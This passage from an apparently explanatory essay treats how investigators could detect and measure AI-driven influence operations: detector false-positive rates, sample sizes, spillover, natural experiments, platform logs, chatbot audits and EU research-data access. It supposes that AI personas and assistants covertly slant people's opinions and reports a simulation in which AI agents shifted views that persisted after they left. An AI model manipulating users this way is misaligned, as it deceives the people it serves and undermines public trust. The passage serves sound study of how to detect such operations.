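Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts, or about 8%, are fake. If half of all accounts were fake, about 99% of those flagged by the same detector would be fake.

Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their method on equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, and their figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the ordinary ones. With the same error rates on the platform above, it would flag 880 fake accounts and about 109,000 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the ordinary accounts in the test had discussed the same topics as the campaigns, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart.

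A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Running another detector with the same error rates on the 10,890 flagged accounts would then leave 810 fake accounts and about 100 genuine ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the errors usually overlap. For example, both detectors may flag a retired man who posts about the waterworks forty times a day.

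Estimating how many fake accounts there are is no easier than identifying them. An analyst who knew both of the detector's error rates could work backwards from the 10,890 flags to 1,000 fake accounts. But if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine accounts and she thought it flagged 0.9%, she would estimate about 2,100. If she thought it flagged 1.1%, her estimate would be below zero. Companies that publish counts of fake accounts should therefore also publish their error rates and how they measured them.

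Platforms can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they act, but then they miss more fakes. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* that missed fakes let the harm grow, while false alarms erode users' trust. A platform might reasonably use a weak signal to decide which accounts a person should review, and require much stronger evidence before banning anyone.

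### How many people a test needs

Suppose the investigator has found an operation in Aldermere and wants to know whether it changed the vote. The cleanest method is to compare people it reached with similar people it didn't reach, ideally chosen at random. If a share *p* would vote yes anyway and the effect is *d*, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

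The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a half-point change in an evenly split vote, the formula gives the 160,000 people per group mentioned earlier. Halving the effect quadruples the number, to 640,000. A survey of 1,500 people, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more.

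If researchers also ask people beforehand, and the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.9 with the later ones, the test needs only 1 − 0.9² = 19% as many people, or about 30,000 in each group. But an investigator who learns of an operation after the vote can't collect those earlier answers.

Advertisers have the same problem even though they know who bought what. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on ad spending was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company could easily fail to tell whether a campaign had lost half its cost or earned a healthy profit.

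Advertising's effect on sales is hard to detect because spending varies so much from one customer to the next. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of spending was commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, a company would need 16 × (10 / 0.05)² = 640,000 customers in each group to detect a 5% rise in sales.

Without random assignment, even a useless advertisement can appear to work, because advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. An influence operation can appear to work for the same reason when it mostly reaches people who already agree with it, as the Russian accounts did in 2016.

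### When the comparison group isn't separate

Random assignment doesn't help much if the two groups talk to each other. Suppose half the residents of Aldermere see a slanted feed, which raises their support for the sale by 2 points. They also talk to their neighbours, which raises support by another point in both groups.

| | From the feed | From neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who see the slanted feed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
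| Residents who don't | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers compare a rise of 3 points with a rise of 1 and report an effect of 2 points. If the whole town had seen the slanted feed, twice as much influence would have come from neighbours and support would have risen by 4 points. The experiment misses half the effect because the comparison group received part of the treatment. The more an operation relies on spillover, the more an ordinary experiment will understate its effect.

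Researchers can keep most of the influence from spreading between groups by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, since people talk mainly to others nearby. But a town of 20,000 adults then counts as only one observation. If towns' results typically differ by 5 points for other reasons, detecting a half-point effect takes 16 × 5² / 0.5² = 1,600 towns in each group. If researchers can use previous elections to predict each town's result to within about 1 point, 64 towns in each group are enough. This design works for a local issue, but less well for an online community whose members are spread across many towns.

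Slow change is even harder to detect. If a feed raised support for a policy by 0.05 points a week, support would be about 5 points higher after two years. A monthly poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 3 points, could not detect a monthly change of about 0.2 points. Pollsters would eventually see the trend, but prices, scandals and generational change also produce trends. Researchers can compare opinion before and after a sudden campaign, but a gradual one that reaches everyone leaves them with no clear baseline period and no unaffected group for comparison.

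The AI accounts may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. In the simulation by He and colleagues, opinions stayed shifted after the AI agents left, provided the agents had been active long enough. A platform that examined the discussion at that point would find only ordinary users who sincerely held their views.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they could reveal about whether an operation existed and what effects it had. An investigator who only needed to prove that an operation existed would rank logs and internal documents highest.

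| Evidence | Is there an operation? | Did it change anything? | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdouts | Not by themselves | Yes, if they are large and spillover is limited | Platforms, and researchers working with them |
| Natural experiments | Usually not | Yes, if exposure changed for unrelated reasons | Anyone with data on exposure and outcomes |
| Platform and developer logs | Often conclusive | They show who saw what, but not what they thought | The companies, regulators and courts |
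| Internal documents | Good on aims, less reliable on deeds | Only if the operator measured effects properly | Leakers, regulators and courts |
| Audits of feeds and chatbots | They show a slant, but not who intended it | Not without an experiment | Outside researchers |
| Coordinated traces | Suggestive | No | Anyone with enough public posts |

A platform can easily measure the effect of its own ranking changes by keeping a holdout, a random group of users who don't get the change, as Twitter did with its chronological feed. It could also use a holdout to measure the effect of someone else's influence operation. Platforms normally remove every account they catch, but a platform could first hide the accounts' posts from a random half of the users who had been seeing them, then survey both halves a few weeks later. This would knowingly leave the other half exposed, so an ethics board might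 allow it only for a short time or for a minor operation.

In a **natural experiment**, events rather than researchers determine who is exposed to a message. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, studied the period between 1996 and 2000, when cable companies added the new conservative channel in some American towns and not in others. It compared more than 9,000 towns and estimated that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel had arrived. The study could detect an effect this small because it covered so many towns and compared each with its own past. The result depends on the assumption that the towns with Fox News weren't already changing differently from the others, which DellaVigna and Kaplan checked but could not prove.

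A platform outage, or a feature released in some regions months before others, could provide a similar test for a feed. Researchers would need the exact dates and places, which companies often don't publish.

**Logs and documents.** A platform's logs can show that a hundred seemingly unrelated accounts share a device or payment card. An AI developer's logs can show what an operator asked a model to write, as they did in the campaign against Takaichi. For a feed, the most useful records would be the formula that ranks posts, the history of changes to it and the company's own experiments. These could show whether someone at the company had added a bonus for posts supporting the sale.

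Internal documents can reveal an aim that no outside measurement would. But they can also mislead. The GoLaxy files, for example, contain plans that the company may never have carried out. The best document would be an operator's own record of a holdout test, with the raw figures.

An auditor can set up test accounts and record what a feed shows them, or ask volunteers to install software that records what they see. A chatbot is easier to audit because an auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times. To detect a 5-percentage-point difference between homeowners and tenants in how often an assistant mentions lower bills, an auditor would need about 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600 answers for each group. Finding a difference would not prove intent, because the slant may come from the training data without anyone having planned it. Test accounts have no real history, so they would miss an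 assistant that treats a user differently after months of conversation. To detect that, auditors would need real users to donate their chats.

Public posts that look coordinated are the weakest evidence of mass manipulation, because genuine movements leave similar patterns and posts don't show what their readers think. Investigations still usually start with them because some platforms let outsiders collect posts without special permission.

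### Access to platform data in the EU

The strongest evidence is mostly on the platforms' own servers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request some of it from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act has given researchers a right to public data, such as open posts and their view counts. For data the public can't see, researchers apply through a portal that opened in autumn 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules in July. Their project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as a risk to elections. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), applicants go through independent vetting and must disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and plans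 for handling the data. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators oversee the process.

Researchers have had trouble getting access to public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. It adds that the data researchers receive differ from what ordinary users see, which is a serious problem for anyone auditing a feed. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky's data are open, TikTok requires an application, and X charges for data except in cases the Act specifies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

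*Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that the newer route requires researchers to specify precisely which data they need, but those who have been refused access may not know enough about what a platform holds to do so. Platforms must provide inventories of their data, but the rules don't specify which categories they must hand over. The paper proposes a guaranteed minimum that includes data on coordination between accounts.

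That would help investigators establish whether an operation exists. It would help less with measuring effects, because it would give them existing data without requiring platforms to run new holdouts. The Act also doesn't cover private conversations with an AI assistant unless the assistant, or the service it belongs to, counts as a very large platform or search engine.

### What would count against the hypothesis

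If every failed search only proves how well the manipulators hide, no evidence could ever count against them. How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an operation is running in Aldermere. If her search would find 80% of such operations and it finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

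If the search would find only 10% of them, the chance falls to 47%. She can estimate which figure is closer by planting test campaigns in a copy of the data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, though this tests only the kinds of campaign she thinks to plant.

The claim that a feed is steering a population would be much weaker if large holdouts of whole towns, kept for a year or more, showed no difference in opinion and were precise enough to rule out a difference of half a point. It would be weaker still if regulators inspected the ranking formula and the company's experiments and found that neither rewarded changing users' opinions or habits. The case against AI assistants would weaken if repeated audits, including audits of donated long-term conversations, found no consistent slant. The case against AI personas would weaken if platform logs showed that real users rarely saw their posts, or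 if an operator's own well-designed tests showed no effect.

Each of these results would count against only one form of the hypothesis. Finding that a feed has no political effect, for example, would not be evidence about what an assistant tells people in private. None of the results could rule out very small effects either, and some elections have been decided by less than 0.1 percentage points. Ruling out a change of 0.1 points in an evenly split vote would take about 4 million people in each group, which only a large platform could supply.
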